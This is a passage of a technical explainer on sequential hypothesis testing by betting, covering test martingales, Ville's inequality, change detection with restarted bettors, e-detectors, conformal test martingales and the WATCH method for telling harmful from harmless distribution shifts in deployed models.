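If p is right, each factor averages at most 1 given the past, so the bets are fair or worse. The wealth is then called a *test martingale* (strictly, a supermartingale if the average can fall below 1).

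*Ville's inequality* states that if p is right, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/a is at most a. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 1/a. Stopping can't turn fair bets into favourable ones, so the average final wealth is still at most 1, and Markov's inequality gives the result. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every observation and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. By contrast, an analyst who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every toss of a fair coin is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

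### How low regret leads to fast detection

Suppose q competes with a class of models $p_\theta$. By the definition of regret,

$$\ln W_n = \max_\theta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y^n)}{p(y^n)} - R(q, y^n).$$

The first term is the evidence against p from the best alternative in the class, chosen in hindsight. On every sequence, the bettor's log wealth equals this term minus the regret, so a regret bound also limits how much evidence the detector can lose by not knowing the alternative.

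If a coin that the operator believes is fair lands heads 80% of the time, each toss adds about 0.193 nats of evidence against fairness on average. A bettor who knew the 80% would need 16 tosses to reach a wealth of 20, or 3.0 nats. After 28 tosses the evidence is 5.4 nats, and the KT rule's regret is at most ½ ln n + ln 2, or 2.4 nats, which leaves 3.0. A KT bettor therefore reaches 20 by about the 28th toss if the share of heads is 80%. In random runs, the wealth reaches 20 by the 19th toss about half the time and by the 28th two thirds of the time, but nearly a fifth of runs take more than 34 tosses.

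The same reasoning applies to data other than coin tosses. Cover's universal portfolio spreads money over every fixed way of dividing it between two investments. One investment can be cash and the other any bet that is fair under normal conditions. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) bounds the portfolio's regret by ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2 on any sequence of returns, or 4.1 nats after 1,000 rounds. *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2025) proves, for bets on whether two streams have the same mean, that a bettor whose regret per round goes to zero eventually detects a real difference with probability 1.

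### When the shift comes late

The regret formula compares the bettor with a single model for the whole stream. If the coin is fair for 1,000 tosses and then changes, no single model fits both periods well, so low regret no longer ensures fast detection.

The table shows roughly how many tosses after the change each of three bettors needs to reach a wealth of 20, if exactly 50% of tosses are heads before the change and 80% after it. The third bettor divides the initial unit among sub-bettors who start at different tosses, with the k-th sub-bettor's share proportional to $k^{-1.1}$. Each sub-bettor holds its share in cash until its starting toss and then follows the KT rule.

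| Betting strategy | Change at the start | After 1,000 fair tosses | After 10,000 fair tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet on 80% heads | 16 | 1,170 | 11,600 |
| KT rule from the first toss | 26 | 210 | 680 |
| A new KT bettor at every toss | 39 | 80 | 94 |

The first strategy loses money over the fair tosses and has to win it back. The KT rule's bets shrink toward zero during the fair period, so it loses little, but it then adapts slowly because most of its counts come from that period. With restarts, the bettor who starts at the change still has their full share, though it is small, and has no counts from before the change. The total wealth is still a test martingale because the shares add up to 1.

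Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that restarts with suitable weights give the smallest possible delay as the time of the change, T, goes to infinity. The delay is about ln T divided by the evidence per observation. In one simulation, the mean of Gaussian data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and a restarted detector was about 350 times faster than one without restarts at the latest change they tested. Both detectors used a single fixed bet, like the first row of the table, which is the case where restarts help most.

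An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can avoid the ln T delay. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give each new bettor a full unit instead of a share. If $L_n$ is the factor by which a bet multiplies money in round n, the total wealth is

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1).$$

After n rounds the bettors have put in n units, so under normal conditions their combined wealth at any stopping time is on average at most the average number of rounds up to then. If the alarm sounds when this wealth reaches 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 rounds. For the coin, a detector that always bets on 80% heads would then need at most about 36 tosses after the change to sound the alarm, however late the change came.

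This guarantee is weaker than Ville's. A false alarm may be certain to come eventually, and the chance of an early one can be substantial even when the average time to a false alarm is long. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that their version, with a threshold of 10,000, has at most a 1% probability of a false alarm in the first 100 rounds.

Shin and colleagues also show that the normal condition need not be a single distribution. They monitored the points margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team and defined normal as an average margin of −1 or worse. The method assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. It did not require a model of the scores or assume that games were independent. Set to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

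### When nobody knows the normal source

All these guarantees assume that the normal model, or the set of allowed normal models, is right. Small errors in the model add up over a long stream. If a coin believed to be fair lands heads 52% of the time, a KT bettor reaches a wealth of 20 after about 9,800 tosses. The alarm is correct in that the coin isn't fair, but the coin's bias has not changed during the stream.

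*Conformal test martingales*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, don't require a model of normal data. Each new input gets a conformal p-value, this time from its rank among all scores so far, with ties broken at random. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform, whatever the source. The bettor bets against uniformity, for example by multiplying wealth by 1.5 − p after each input, a factor that averages 1 when p is uniform. If a new camera makes every p-value close to 0, wealth grows by almost half with each image and reaches 20 after about eight images.

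The bettor may look only at the p-values, and this restriction makes profitable bets possible. *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that a martingale that uses the full data and is fair for every exchangeable source can never change, so it has no power.

A conformal test martingale can also detect the stuck camera. Suppose its pictures of the grazing horse all have nearly the same score, so their p-values always fall in the same tenth of the range. The bet 1.5 − p may not gain from this, but a KT-style rule that learns how often each tenth occurs will. Its wealth is 39 after four such pictures. If a new bettor starts at every picture, with shares as in the table, their total wealth reaches 20 by the tenth picture from the stuck camera, even if 1,000 ordinary pictures came first.

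An alarm means only that the stream is not exchangeable. A regular cycle between day and night breaks exchangeability without any fault in the system. The method can also lose evidence after a real shift, because the new scores join the pool used for ranking. If 100 old scores are followed by 100 higher ones, the next high score ranks somewhere in the top half instead of at the top.

### Ranking against a fixed reference set

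Keeping the comparison set fixed avoids this contamination, but the operator then has to allow for the fact that the set is only a sample. Shaer and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to do this, which Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on. Let $\hat p$ be the share of reference scores that are no higher than the new one, and ε a limit on how far this share can be from the true one. A bet of size η, between −1 and 1, multiplies wealth by

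$$1 + \kappa\left(\eta\left(\hat p - \tfrac12\right) - |\eta|\,\varepsilon\right),$$

where κ is a constant that keeps the wealth from going negative. The term |η|ε acts as a tax that cancels any profit the bettor could make from errors in the reference set.

With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence in the limit, ε is 0.043. The betting wealth can then grow in the long run only if the average rank moves above 0.543 or below 0.457. A shift that spreads scores equally in both directions leaves the average rank at one half, so these bets do not detect it. With a 5% alarm level, the total false-alarm probability is at most 9.75%, because the limit may also fail to hold for the reference set drawn.

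Shaer and colleagues' betting rule has several settings to tune, and Liu and colleagues found that its median delay grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal scores. They replace it with a universal portfolio that divides money between cash, a bet on higher scores and a bet on lower ones, and they restart it at every round. In tests on synthetic data and corrupted photographs, this detector caught the shift two to five times faster when it came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal scores. They also prove that any detector that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm must have a delay of order ln T, even if it knows both sources. The new detector's main drawback is that its computation grows slightly faster than the square of the stream's length.

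### Ignoring harmless shifts

Even a detector that works well may raise alarms about harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the model's inputs change, but predictions for this group are easy and remain reliable.

WATCH runs two martingales, one that uses only the inputs and a second that also uses the true labels. When the first detects a change, the system estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and uses these estimates to weight the second martingale's conformal p-values. An alarm from the second martingale then means either that the relation between inputs and labels has changed or that the weights don't describe the new inputs.

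In a test on medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless change after 500 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, but the standard conformal martingale raised an alarm. The weighted one did not. In tests on three data sets, the weighted martingale took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect harmful changes in the relation between inputs and labels, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracks prediction errors directly. The standard martingale was just as fast, so the weights helped avoid alarms over harmless changes without slowing detection. But WATCH needs the true labels soon after each prediction, and in many applications they arrive late or never.

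The first four versions of the WATCH paper wrongly claimed that weighted p-values are always independent if the weights are right. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is uniform but two of them are dependent, so the bets may no longer be fair. The fifth version adds the condition that each new observation can depend on the earlier values but not on their order. The type of shift they tested meets this condition, so they say their experiments are unaffected.

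Monitoring is harder still when the model keeps learning from the stream. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines the exchangeability assumption when the monitored model also produces the scores. If the model updates after every input, the same image can get different scores at different times. The scores may then not be exchangeable even though the inputs are, and an alarm could reflect the model's own learning rather than a shift in the stream. Computing the scores with a frozen copy of the model avoids this problem, but those scores can't show whether the updated model still works.
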